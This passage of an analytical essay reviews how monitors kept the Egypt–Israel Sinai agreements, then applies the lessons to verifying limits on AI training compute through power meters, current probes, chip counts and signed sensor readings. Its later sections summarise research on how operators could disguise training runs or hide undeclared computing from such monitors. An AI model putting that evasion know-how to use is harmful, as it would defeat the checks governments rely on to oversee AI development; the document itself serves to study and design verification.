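The MFO had already started to reduce its posts. Daily News Egypt's *Peacekeeping in Sinai* reports that in early 2013 it closed two remote sites and removed the staff from a third. After an American review in the summer of 2015, the United States sent another 75 soldiers to protect North Camp. The Atlantic Council reports that in November 2015 the Director General, David Satterfield, announced that the MFO was moving some administrative and supply work south, despite Israeli protests.

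In the spring of 2016 the MFO withdrew from seven outposts in northern Sinai, and by June it had left three more in the centre and south. Together these were about two-fifths of the 25 outposts it had manned in 2015. It had started with 44 remote sites in 1982. The MFO also moved its military headquarters and most of its troops to South Camp, near Sharm el-Sheikh.

The American government wanted technology to replace some of the soldiers. *Future of Sinai's MFO in question*, an article from the Australia/Israel & Jewish Affairs Council, reported that US defence secretary Ash Carter had formally told Egypt and Israel of plans to rely more on remote sensing. This would probably involve ground cameras and aerial and satellite images. The Washington Institute also mentioned radio direction-finding equipment, which locates transmitters.

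MFO staff would still have had to maintain the cameras, as AIJAC pointed out, so they would have had to drive the same dangerous roads, though less often.

A camera could do much of the work of an observation post, where observers watch one place and report what passes, but it could hardly replace the Civilian Observer Unit. The unit's inspectors may need to enter a shed to see whether it contains a tank, or ask a commander which units are sleeping in a barracks.

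The MFO kept a presence in the north. In May 2022 it announced that it had finished expanding a remote site there, and in 2026 it was still using North Camp for training and visits by diplomats.

### Cameras for Tiran island

The clearest plan to replace people with cameras is for Tiran, the island at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba. The MFO had an observation post there to help ensure that ships could pass. Egypt transferred the island to Saudi Arabia in 2017, which left the monitors in a country that is not party to the peace treaty.

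The White House's *Results of Bilateral Meeting* (2022) announced in July that the MFO's personnel would leave Tiran by the end of that year. Saudi Arabia wanted to develop the area for tourism and had agreed to keep the existing commitments there. The MFO would make "alternative arrangements" to protect free navigation for all parties, including Israel.

A week later, Williams of Reuters quoted an official who said a camera system would replace the peacekeepers. Other officials told him the MFO already had cameras at its base in Sharm el-Sheikh, about 4 km across the water, and would upgrade them. A diplomat who had visited Tiran said the island had cameras too. If the MFO kept the island's cameras running, Israel and Saudi Arabia might have to coordinate on security, although they had no formal relations.

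Both accounts describe a planned system. In April 2025 the MFO still listed its coastal patrol among the units that observe and report, so cameras had not replaced the boats.

Cameras are well suited to monitoring shipping because a blockade has to be visible to work, and a cargo ship is much harder to hide than a tank. Israel also mainly needs to know whether its ships can get through, which it would learn from its own ships. The people on Tiran probably mattered more as a sign of the commitment than as a source of information, and the Israeli ambassador in Washington stressed that the new arrangement would preserve that commitment.

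### Israel's complaints since 2025

In early 2025, Israeli officials began to complain publicly about Egypt's forces. Yechiel Leiter, Israel's ambassador in Washington, said that Egypt was seriously violating the treaty and was building bases in the Sinai suitable only for offensive operations.

That September, Axios reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had asked the Trump administration to press Egypt to reduce its forces. Israeli officials told Axios that Egypt had extended runways so fighter jets could use them and built underground facilities that could store missiles.

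Egypt's State Information Service replied that the troops were there to protect the border against terrorism and smuggling. It said Egypt had coordinated their presence in advance with the other parties to the treaty.

This reply mostly addresses the troops. If Israel approved them as an exception, their arrival did not violate the treaty, however many there were. Israel could still say that the insurgency had weakened and the troops should leave. Israel and Egypt would then disagree about when a temporary exception ends, which is hard to settle by counting soldiers.

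Whether the construction complies with the treaty depends more on each site's location and contents than on its existence. Egypt may station only unarmed, non-combat aircraft in Zone A and may build only civilian airfields in any zone. But a civilian airport may also need a long runway, and the treaty does not set a maximum length. An underground store in Zone A could be one of the installations permitted to the Egyptian division there, while the same store in Zone C would be much harder to justify.

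The observers are well placed to establish those facts, because they inspect infrastructure in all the zones and Israel can request an extra visit. They would find it much harder to judge how Egypt intends to use a building. An empty bunker is consistent with both Egypt's account and Israel's suspicion that missiles might arrive later.

The MFO has publicly supported neither side. At its annual meeting in February 2025, its leaders briefed Egyptian, Israeli and American delegations on the previous year's inspections, but the MFO's public summary doesn't include the findings. Its account of the January 2026 meeting mentions "advanced verification work in key areas", which it doesn't name, and what it describes as efforts to help the two governments talk.

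Nine days after that meeting, Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, met the Director General, Elizabeth Dibble, in Cairo. They discussed ways to strengthen cooperation, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt’s FM holds talks with head of Multinational Force and Observers* (2026).

None of the news summaries that the MFO published between January and October 2026 mentions a complaint about treaty violations. They cover events such as visits and exercises. In October, the MFO announced that Egypt and Israel had both approved Grant Motley, a New Zealand officer, as its next force commander.

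### What secrecy gains and costs

According to the INSS analysis, the MFO stopped publishing its annual report in 2015 because people had used the reports for political ends. The Director General's report of November 2015 was public, so it was probably one of the last. The MFO still publishes audited accounts, which show how much it spends on fuel and travel but not what its observers find.

Egypt and Israel both receive the monitors' findings, which are otherwise kept secret. This secrecy makes a violation easier to correct, because an Egyptian commander, for example, can move a battalion back without his government having to explain the mistake to its newspapers. Orion contrasts this with UN forces in the region, whose reports to the Security Council have often given governments an occasion to denounce each other.

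Secrecy probably also made it easier to agree on exceptions. An Israeli minister who approved Egyptian tanks near the border could expect criticism at home, as could an Egyptian minister who had to ask Israel for permission to send Egyptian troops to Egyptian territory. Publishing every request would have embarrassed both, perhaps enough to make them refuse exceptions they thought were sensible.

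The exceptions have also made the published limits a poor guide to what is allowed. A satellite photograph of 50 tanks in Zone C would once have been good evidence of a violation, but it now proves little to anyone who doesn't know what Israel has approved. In 2025 both governments made public claims about compliance, and outsiders could not compare either claim with the MFO's findings. A government can therefore exaggerate with little risk that the MFO will contradict it.

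The MFO's own work is also difficult to judge. The organization says its neutrality has never been in doubt, but it does not publish the number of violations, how long governments take to correct them, or which places its observers could not reach. The Sinai Field Mission's totals are public, including the embarrassing 67 violations attributed to Israel, and they show a good deal about how well that system worked.

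The MFO could help outsiders somewhat by publishing yearly totals after a delay, without naming places or units, but even cautious reports can cause trouble. Its annual reports were already discreet. When local media said in May 2014 that militants had fired at MFO forces or at North Camp, the MFO's report mentioned only a "stray round" inside the camp. The MFO still stopped publishing the reports because they were too useful to people with political aims.

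## Did the monitors help to keep the peace?

The monitors probably helped to keep the peace mainly by making Sinai II possible. Israel would not leave the Giddi and Mitla passes without monitors there, and its withdrawal put a wide buffer zone between the Israeli and Egyptian armies. It is much harder to show that the monitors deterred an attack, or that they built the confidence that led to the 1979 peace treaty.

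The evidence that the monitors detected violations is stronger. The Americans reported 90 in four years, all minor, though nobody knows how many they missed. But a monitor can detect violations without preventing any. President Carter (1978), in *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, reported 22 violations in six months, all by aircraft, so the ground sensors caught no unauthorised patrol or vehicle in that time. We can't tell from the list of violations whether the two armies stayed out because they expected to be caught or because they had no reason to go in.

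### The 1977 audit

According to Vannoni, GAO's auditors visited the mission in the spring of 1977 to check it against the terms Congress had set. They spoke to American, UN, Egyptian and Israeli officials. Their report, published on 6 June, covered October 1975 to July 1976. The sensors ran for less than five months of that period.

The auditors found that the mission had met its terms and that its management was generally satisfactory. They thought it had adequate evacuation plans and adequate procedures for keeping out people with intelligence connections. Mission staff told them that the equipment had caused no technical problems and that technicians needed little training to use it. UN officials said their work and the Americans' complemented each other, and Egyptian and Israeli officials fully accepted the American presence.

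The most important conclusion of GAO's audit, which Vannoni quotes, was that the mission's surveillance, inspection and reporting were "of secondary importance to the actual American presence". Although technology could have replaced some of the staff, GAO expected the number of Americans to stay at about 165 to maintain that presence.

GAO was checking whether the mission obeyed Congress, and did not try to estimate whether war would have been more likely without the mission. Its judgement about presence also relied partly on what mission officials said about the 1975 negotiations. Surveillance may have become more important once the mission was running. The Israeli army was sending vehicles through the fog to test the American camp, which would soon have lost credibility with the army if its sensors had been useless.

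### Siilasvuo's criticism and Vannoni's reply

General Siilasvuo, who commanded UNEF II before becoming the UN's chief coordinator, thought the Americans added very little security. He gave them only two pages in his memoirs, *In the Service of Peace in the Middle East* (1992). In the passages Vannoni quotes, he objects that they watched a tiny part of the desert, did not have the best hills for observation and used "surprisingly modest and old-fashioned" equipment. He concluded that they could only supplement the warning Israel already had from its own system and UNEF II.

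Siilasvuo was right about the size of the area. According to GAO, the mission's change to inspections in 1980 made it responsible for 15,600 square miles (about 40,000 km²), 65 times the area it had watched with sensors.

Vannoni replies that the Americans were there to supplement the other systems. The Israeli and Egyptian surveillance stations could see deep into the other side's territory, but they had only short-range optical devices for watching the ground around them, with no view of the Mitla Pass and a limited view of the Giddi. Israel could therefore have known about an Egyptian division on the canal and still missed a battalion entering the Mitla at night.

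He also argues that small places can decide the fate of whole regions, citing the Strait of Tiran in 1967. The strait was important, but the example does little to show that monitors are valuable, because UN soldiers had been watching the strait from Sharm el-Sheikh and Egypt had them removed before it announced the blockade.

Vannoni argues more convincingly that both armies could easily understand the old equipment, because its sensors were simple and had a long record of use. A more advanced system might have made them suspect that the Americans were also gathering intelligence for themselves.

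The sensors would have given Israel only a short warning. A tank column moving at 20 km/h would have taken about 75 minutes to drive the 25 km through the Giddi, and the Americans could have alerted Jerusalem in the first five minutes. That would have left too little time to call up the reserves, but enough to send aircraft and alert the troops just east of the passes. The warning would have mattered most if Israel's J-1 surveillance station and aircraft had missed the preparations. Israel had been surprised in 1973, so it was reasonable to guard against another surprise, and Siilasvuo probably undervalued the warning.

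Both men had reasons to favour their own side. Siilasvuo was defending the force he had commanded. Vannoni worked at Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center and wanted to show that similar systems could work in other regions.

### Did the Americans deter an attack?

Despite his criticism, Siilasvuo wrote that the American presence "had a strong restrictive effect on attacks from either side". He explained that UN troops restrained an attacker because he had to either order them out of the way, which would warn the enemy, or drive through them and face the world's condemnation. He admitted that no attacker had tested UNEF II in this way. In south Lebanon in 1982, the UN force was passive and the attacker, Israel, did not care about world opinion.

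Driving through Americans would have been riskier, at least for two governments that wanted American money and weapons. *Time* reported that the Americans wore bright orange uniforms to stand out against the sand, but that they "could scarcely halt an armored column". According to Vannoni, a State Department officer at the mission told *Aviation Week* in 1976 that each side considered the Americans "an effective deterrent with respect to the other".

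These are opinions from people close to the operation. Stronger evidence would be a war plan or meeting minutes showing that Egyptian or Israeli leaders considered an attack and dropped the idea because of the monitors. Without such evidence, it is impossible to tell whether the monitors deterred an attack or nobody wanted to make one.

There is better evidence that the monitors reduced the risk of accidental fighting. They helped correct the Israeli major who was threatening to shoot down what he took for Egyptian helicopters. His superiors might have refused him permission anyway, but in this case the monitors' information was relevant to a specific decision about using force, and we know roughly what would have happened if he had acted on his mistake.

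### Trust in the monitors and trust in the enemy

Vannoni writes that the increased confidence from UN and American monitoring was "a major contributor" to the Camp David agreement of September 1978, which led to the peace treaty. The American government had hoped for this from the start. Ford (1976) told Congress in April 1976 that the system would help create a "climate of confidence" for further progress.

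Leaders on both sides came to praise the mission. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, Fahmi, the Egyptian foreign minister, had opposed having Americans in the Sinai but later commended their work. Peres said no other part of Sinai II had done as much to reduce tension. He claimed that the American technicians were there largely because he had insisted on them, and that his colleagues had seen him as the father of "a very unwelcome baby" until most of them changed their minds. Fahmi's praise is more persuasive than Peres's because Fahmi had started as a sceptic, while Peres considered the idea his own.

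But the praise from Egypt and Israel shows that they trusted the Americans, not necessarily each other. Israel wanted the Americans to watch the passes because it did not trust Egypt, and it could have been pleased with their work for years without coming to trust Egypt more.

Some evidence suggests that this distrust continued. After Ezer Weizman became Israel's defence minister in June 1977, he gave Siilasvuo a complaint about Egyptian violations to take to Cairo. General el-Gamasy, by then Egypt's war minister, did not receive Siilasvuo, and a regional commander said that Gamasy was on leave. JTA's *Egypt Ignoring Latest Israel Complaints of Sinai Accord Violations* also reported that Shmuel Gonen, who had commanded Israel's forces in the Sinai when the 1973 war began, had warned that the situation dangerously resembled October 1973. Gonen had lost his command early in that war, so he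 had reason to worry about missing the signs again.

In May 1978, more than two years after the sensors began operating, Israel's president, Ephraim Katzir, asked Siilasvuo at a reception, "can we trust the Egyptians?" Siilasvuo replied that he would not trust anybody, and advised Israel to build economic and other ties that would give Egypt an interest in keeping the agreement. Roberts, the mission's former deputy director, told ADST he did not believe the Americans had earned the full trust of either side even after two years.

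The monitors may have helped build confidence that an Israeli withdrawal could work. Israel had given up the passes and no Egyptian army had come through them. The treaty then used many of the same methods, including force limits, buffer zones and outside inspectors, over a much larger area.

Itshak Lederman, an Israeli lieutenant colonel who studied the agreements for his doctorate, made a similar argument in 1989. In a passage that Vannoni quotes, he credits the treaty partly to the "prompt execution" of Sinai II and partly to the successful operation of its verification system. But prompt execution could have built confidence by itself, since seeing Israel leave the passes on time would have reassured Egypt even without sensors there.

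### Political will and combined methods

Lederman thought that even a complex monitoring system could work if both governments had the political will and a way to coordinate with everyone involved. He also considered the right combination of technology and people vital, but he put political interests first. As evidence, he pointed to the change from UNEF II to the MFO, when Egypt and Israel replaced most of their monitoring organisation without damaging their agreement.

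According to Vannoni, Brian Mandell, a professor at Carleton University in Canada, warned in *The Sinai Experience* (1988) that two governments might want an agreement but lack the organisation and technical skill to verify it. Outsiders could then help them negotiate, design the verification system and make its people, procedures and equipment work together.

The American monitors made it easier for Egypt and Israel to carry out an agreement that both governments wanted, but they would have been much less useful if either government had intended to break it. Egyptian and Israeli officers had held no direct talks for about 25 years before they met at Kilometre 101 in 1973, and they could hardly have built and run a joint warning system two years later.

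*Genesis* lists reasons for the mission's success, "foremost" among them the determination of both governments to honour Sinai II and keep negotiating. This is a useful admission because the mission had every reason to take credit for itself. The list also includes the mission's impartiality and clearly defined job.

Much of the rest concerns management. The planners set up a small new organisation instead of giving the work to an existing agency, and other departments supported it. Flexible contracting rules, a private contractor and equipment from military stocks saved time. These choices help to explain why the mission opened on schedule and ran well, but they explain little about why Egypt and Israel did not fight.

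### Other reasons for peace

Egypt went to war in 1973 to recover the Sinai, then recovered it by agreement between 1974 and 1982. An attack during those years would have put the rest of Israel's withdrawal at risk.

Sadat had also turned from the Soviet Union to the United States. If Egypt had attacked Israel, it would probably have lost its new source of money and weapons without being able to rely on the old one. This incentive to keep the peace grew after the treaty. GAO's *Forging A New Defense Relationship With Egypt* (1982) describes Egypt as one of the largest recipients of American military aid and lists other cooperation, such as joint exercises and visits by the US Navy. Large-scale military aid explains the peace after 1979 better than it explains the calm of 1976, but Sadat was already hoping for American weapons in 1975.

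The military balance was another reason for caution. Egypt attacked by surprise in 1973 and still ended the war with its Third Army surrounded. Israel had more to gain from keeping Egypt out of any future Arab war than from recapturing desert it had agreed to leave.

Some of these causes are hard to separate from the monitors. Ford told the leaders of Congress in 1975 that there would have been no agreement without the American role in the warning system, and GAO later described an explicit American presence as a precondition for both sides. Ford was trying to get the mission approved at the time. But the agreement Egypt and Israel signed that September did not take effect until Congress approved the American role, which gives his claim some support. If he was right, the monitors helped bring about the return of territory, which gave Egypt a reason not to attack.

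### Comparing the Sinai with other cases

Changes in the monitoring over time provide a rough test of these explanations. For almost two years under Sinai I, the armies stood much closer together with no American sensors between them, and there was no war. UNEF II's mandate ended in July 1979 and the sensors shut down in January 1980, and no war followed. In 2016 the MFO left several posts in northern Sinai, and Egypt and Israel remained at peace.

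If any one of these systems had been the only thing preventing war between the two countries, its absence should have been dangerous. This is a weak test because some outside monitor was always present. War followed within three weeks of UNEF I's departure in 1967, but the withdrawal may not have caused it. Egypt had already moved its army towards the border when it asked the force to leave, so the decision that brought on the crisis may also have led to the withdrawal.

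The Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, are a useful comparison because the United States never set up a similar mission there, although Peres suggested that the Sinai Field Mission could be a model. Israel and Syria signed a disengagement agreement in 1974, with a UN-controlled strip and limited-force zones much like those of Sinai I. Syria recovered only a little territory and remained a Soviet ally. The line still stayed mostly quiet for decades, even though the two countries never signed a peace treaty.

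The Golan case suggests that two hostile armies could keep a ceasefire without American sensors, and that a peace treaty needed much more than monitoring. Egypt differed from Syria most obviously in recovering its land and forming a new relationship with the United States, though Syria's leaders also had different aims from Sadat's.

Two cases can't settle the question, but a larger comparison gives some support to the idea that monitors help. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the American political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied how long peace lasted after wars between states. She found that it lasted longer when agreements included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeeping and joint commissions. She allowed for other influences, including how decisively one side had won and how costly the war had been.

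Sinai II had all three of these measures. Fortna's result makes it less likely that the peace would have lasted just as well without them. But it can't show how much of the effect in the Sinai came from the American sensors rather than the 4,000 UN soldiers or the empty desert between the armies.

### Claims about the MFO

In 1995 GAO reported that American, Egyptian, Israeli and MFO officials all believed the force had helped to sustain the peace since 1982. Their agreement is some evidence that it did, because Egypt and Israel were paying for the force and could have replaced it if both thought it useless. But they may also have valued it as a way to keep the United States involved.

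Orion and Thompson (2020), in *Avoiding an Epic Mistake*, go further and write that the MFO "has protected Israel-Egypt peace" for almost four decades. They were trying to persuade the Pentagon to keep its troops in the Sinai, and by then relations between Egypt and Israel had also changed in many other ways. Vannoni suggests that the MFO's low profile may be the best evidence of its effectiveness, but the force would also be likely to have a low profile if it had little to do.

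The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2020) argues, in a narrower claim that is easier to check, that Israel's confidence in the MFO's verification allows Egypt to send extra forces into the Sinai to fight insurgents. Israel approved such deployments and the MFO tracked them, though the two armies might have managed something similar through their direct line.

### What the $92.7 million bought

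The sensor operation cost $92.7 million from 1976 to January 1980, according to Vannoni. Torgerson gives a first-year cost of $30 million. The mission then became much cheaper to run. Carter (1979), in *United States Sinai Support Mission Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report*, put the cost at $11.7 million for the 1978 financial year and expected the same for 1979.

At those rates, four years would have cost about $65 million, so the total probably includes other spending. GAO recorded $13 million in help for Egypt's surveillance station and $10 million in equipment for the UN force, which could account for most of the difference.

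The sensors did not save money by replacing UN soldiers. *Genesis* claims that advanced surveillance could reduce the force needed to watch a long border or a large area by 50 to 75 per cent. The Sinai mission did not test this claim, because the UN kept about 4,000 soldiers there while the Americans operated the sensors.

The mission cost about $1 million for each violation it reported, but the United States was mostly paying for an Israeli withdrawal, which the mission secured after months of diplomacy had failed. The mission's total cost was less than a fifth of the $500 million in aid that the Ford administration planned to request for Egypt in a single year. A system with hardly any Americans might have cost less, but Israel probably would not have given up the passes in exchange for one.

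## What could outside sensors establish at an AI facility?

Outside sensors could establish roughly how much computing an AI facility was able to do over a given period, and could help show whether anyone had moved its chips or bypassed its meters. On their own, they could not show that the operator had kept to a limit on training a particular model, because permitted and forbidden computing use the same chips and can look alike from outside. In the Sinai, by contrast, anyone who saw a tank in the Giddi Pass could tell that it was forbidden.

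### A limit on training one model

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a single AI model. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and training means adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit its data. The agreement does not limit inference, which is the later work of answering users' requests.

The figure has a precedent in an American executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use a threshold on training computation, because they think AI safety research is not yet advanced enough to support a more direct rule about dangerous models.

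*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the job of checking such rules into separate claims: that the work an operator declares is genuine and obeys the rules, that known facilities have done no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden facilities. Outside sensors mainly help detect undeclared work at known facilities. They could not detect a training run at a hidden site, just as the sensors in the Sinai passes could not count Egyptian battalions near the canal.

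### What 100 megawatts can do

A facility's electricity supply gives a first estimate of what it could train. Take a data centre that draws 100 megawatts. Assume that each AI accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs large models, accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. Assume also that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The calculation then has three steps:

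1. **Chips:** 100,000 kilowatts divided by 1.4 gives about 71,000 accelerators.
2. **Speed:** Together they perform about 2.9 × 10^19 operations a second.
3. **Time:** They need about 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

Both assumptions are round numbers, not a particular product's specifications. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, so the example implies a maximum of about 8 × 10^14 operations per second. The A100, an accelerator whose specifications Nvidia published in 2020, reaches only 3.12 × 10^14 with the 16-bit numbers that training typically uses, so the example needs a newer chip. A chip that did twice as much work with the same electricity would reach the limit in about 20 days. A verifier would therefore need to know which chips the building contained as well as how much power it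 drew.

Larger facilities would reach the limit sooner. According to Baker and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models were already using close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. At the assumed speed, 300,000 chips would reach the limit in less than ten days. The MFO's inspectors go out at least twice a month, and at that pace a training run could start and finish between visits. Meters that record continuously would avoid this problem.

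The power calculation is better at ruling out a violation than at proving one. Under these assumptions, if the meter recorded the equivalent of only 20 days at full power, the facility could not have performed 10^26 operations. If the meter recorded 60 days, the facility might have exceeded the limit, or it might have spent the whole time serving users.

Even if the operator admitted that all of the computation was training, the total would not show whether it had obeyed the rule. Two models trained with 0.7 × 10^26 operations each would comply, while one trained with 1.4 × 10^26 would not, and both cases could use the same amount of electricity.

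### What each measurement reveals

Electricity is one of several things that a verifier could measure without reading the operator's models or data.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | What it would leave open | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The most computing the site could have done, and sometimes a pattern typical of training | Which model the chips worked on, and often what kind of work it was | Ordinary meters exist; researchers have tested detection methods on single chips and in simulations |
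| Cooling | Whether the heat leaving the building matches the metered electricity | What the chips were doing | A proposed cross-check on the meters |
| Number of accelerators | The site's maximum capacity | How the operator used them, and whether it has more elsewhere | Counting is simple; tracing chips from the factory onwards is a proposal |
| Seals | Whether someone opened a server or moved a meter | What happened inside a server that stayed closed | Tamper-proof server enclosures still need development |
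| Cameras | Whether someone removed chips or added cables | Anything out of view, and all the computing | A proposed supplement to other checks |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Whether the groups were working together | The purpose of the work, unless the device also reads the data | Suitable devices still need development or selection |

Measurements of electricity and heat are more useful together, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. If the cooling system removed much more heat than the metered electricity could explain, the site might have a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues suggest this comparison as a rough check, along with inspections for such cables and generators.

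Traffic between chips could help distinguish one large job from many small ones. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results repeatedly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can serve different users independently. Heavy, regular traffic between thousands of chips would therefore suggest a single large job. But a device that only measured the volume of traffic could not show what the job was. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record random samples of the data itself to compare with the declared work. Such devices would reveal more, but they could also expose the secrets the operator wants to protect.

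A verifier who counted the chips at one site would learn little about how many the operator had elsewhere. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. The 71,000 in the example would be less than 2% of them. To find large hidden collections, a verifier could track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

Meters could go into use sooner than most of the other devices. A few standard ones might be enough for a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely could require thousands of devices and changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues warn that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that operators could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

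### How much work a power meter can miss

The 41-day calculation assumes that every operation uses the same amount of electricity, but the amount varies. Kimpson and colleagues found that, on an A100, changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the values being processed altered it by a factor of 1.88. A dishonest operator could therefore do the declared work with less electricity and use the electricity saved for hidden work, without raising the total on the meter.

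They then calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of that capacity. The verifier knows that this work used 16-bit numbers, but each operation could have cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a range of 1.09. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds the equivalent of 0.13 picojoules. A hidden operation with 8-bit numbers costs as little as 0.51 picojoules and takes half the time. Energy and time each limit the hidden work:

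- **Energy:** (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 = 1.16
- **Time:** (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers. If the declared work took up more or less of the chip, either time or energy would limit the hidden work to a smaller amount.

This worst case is pessimistic, partly because the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. If the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, as training probably would, the figure would fall to 0.66. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of dishonest runs to that of honest ones and hid work equal to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

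More information would narrow the gap. The figure falls to 0.34 if the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own chips and knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, but Kimpson and colleagues say no method of checking clock speed is ready for use. The figure falls to 0.059 with further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's background power.

Even an error of 0.059 could matter at a large site. If it applied to all 71,000 chips in the example, each with a maximum speed of 8 × 10^14 operations per second, the operator could hide 10^26 operations, enough for a large training run, in a little under a year. This is only an illustration, because the measurements came from a few chips of one older type, and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a formula for a whole facility.

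### Telling training from inference

A verifier could also look for signs of training in the facility's power use. When many chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results, repeating the cycle about once a second. Power use rises and falls with each cycle, while during inference it usually varies less regularly.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method of finding this rhythm in simulated data. From five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, which is a modest requirement compared with putting a sensor on every chip.

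They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one still escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day of monitoring, but in small-scale tests it required 93% more computation to achieve the same result. At that rate, a 41-day training run would take about 78 days. Disguise could require less extra computation for larger models, since the test model had only 30 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

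The method also needs testing at a real facility. Some kinds of inference and non-AI computing have a rhythm similar to that of training, and equipment between the chips and the meter can smooth out the training rhythm. A limit like the one in the example would also allow smaller training runs, so detecting training would not by itself show a violation. Detecting a truck in the Mitla Pass had the same limitation, because nearly all the trucks had permission to be there.

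Sensors closer to the chips can distinguish more kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a more recent accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. A program trained on recordings of some of the models distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on the others.

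Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They trained the program on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the other. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These are strong results for a single chip in a laboratory, but neither the facility meter nor the probe can show how many operations went into one model.

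### Looking for undeclared work

Another approach is to record sensor readings during permitted work and investigate any later readings that differ. Scher and Thiergart had discussed this idea, and Kimpson (2026) tested it on one H200 GPU in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current and fitted a statistical model only to the declared work (inference and idle time). The model detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

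If all 71,000 chips had the same rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 8,000 false alarms an hour. The Sinai operators dealt with about 200 detections a day. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, and the chip was idle most of the time. A verifier could reduce the number of alarms to investigate by monitoring a sample of chips, or by responding only when many of them raised alarms together. A run large enough to break the limit within a year would need thousands of chips, so it should trigger many alarms.

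An alarm in this system means only that the work is undeclared; the work may be permitted, and may not even be training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. It also detected a training process that discarded all its results and so left the model unchanged. An alarm at an AI facility would therefore start an investigation, and the operator might have an innocent explanation, whereas a duty officer in the Sinai could treat an unauthorised jeep as a violation as soon as someone had identified it.

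The monitor also depends on an honest baseline, as the Americans' inventory of J-1 did. Kimpson found that leaving a permitted kind of work out of the baseline usually caused constant alarms, which would at least reveal the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording the baseline, the monitor could miss later training without raising an alarm. The verifier would therefore have to witness the recordings, and to make them on several days, because a monitor using a short baseline from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

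A monitor that raises no alarm might be working properly or might have stopped detecting anything. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier deliberately run some training to test the monitor, much as the Sinai sensor fields were tested. Some of this training has to closely resemble the declared work, because a monitor with a corrupted baseline still detected obvious training and would have passed an easier test. Similarly, a Sinai sensor that responded to a truck might have missed a person on foot.

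### Proving that a reading is genuine

UN patrols and American observers backed up the Sinai sensors, but at an AI facility the host owns the building, employs the guards and controls the wiring. A verifier would have to rely more heavily on the sensor readings while having less control over the site.

The chips already measure their power use and temperature, but the operator's software reports the results. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could invent the figures or replay readings recorded during permitted work. A separate sensor avoids this problem if the verifier can be sure that the readings come from it.

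A digital signature can provide that assurance. The sensor uses a secret key to attach a code to each reading, together with the time and a serial number. Anyone with the matching public key can check which sensor produced the reading and whether someone has altered it. Missing or repeated serial numbers would reveal deleted or replayed readings. The readings could remain unencrypted, like the radio signals in the Sinai, so the host could check what information was leaving the building.

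A signature cannot show that the sensor is still on the right cable. Someone could move the sensor to a different cable, or bring in extra electricity through an unmetered one. The sensor would then sign accurate readings that misrepresent the facility's electricity use. Someone who extracted the secret key could also forge readings.

Physical protection therefore matters as much as the signature. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident enclosures, which show signs of damage if someone opens them, and routine inspections of a random sample. Tamper-proof enclosures, which would prevent interference, are much harder to make. Cameras could watch the sensors and seals between inspections, but they would also need protection against tampering.

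The host would also have reason to distrust the equipment, since a sensor could hide a device for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same equipment, built to simple designs they have all examined. The host could keep the sensors off the internet, scan them and take a random sample apart. Inspectors could read the records on site under the host's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The Sinai sensors had a similar advantage because they were simple and unclassified.

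Even a genuine sensor might reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and internal numbers of AI models. A verifier could reduce this risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second, but the program performed almost as well with 1/256 as many. They did not test whether the reduced data could still reveal secrets.

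### Counting chips and asking limited questions

Gate checks like those in the Sinai would carry over fairly well to a data centre and would not require access to a model. An inspector could count the accelerators, much as the Americans counted people, vehicles and weapons at J-1 and E-1. The inspector could also seal the servers and record every chip that entered or left.

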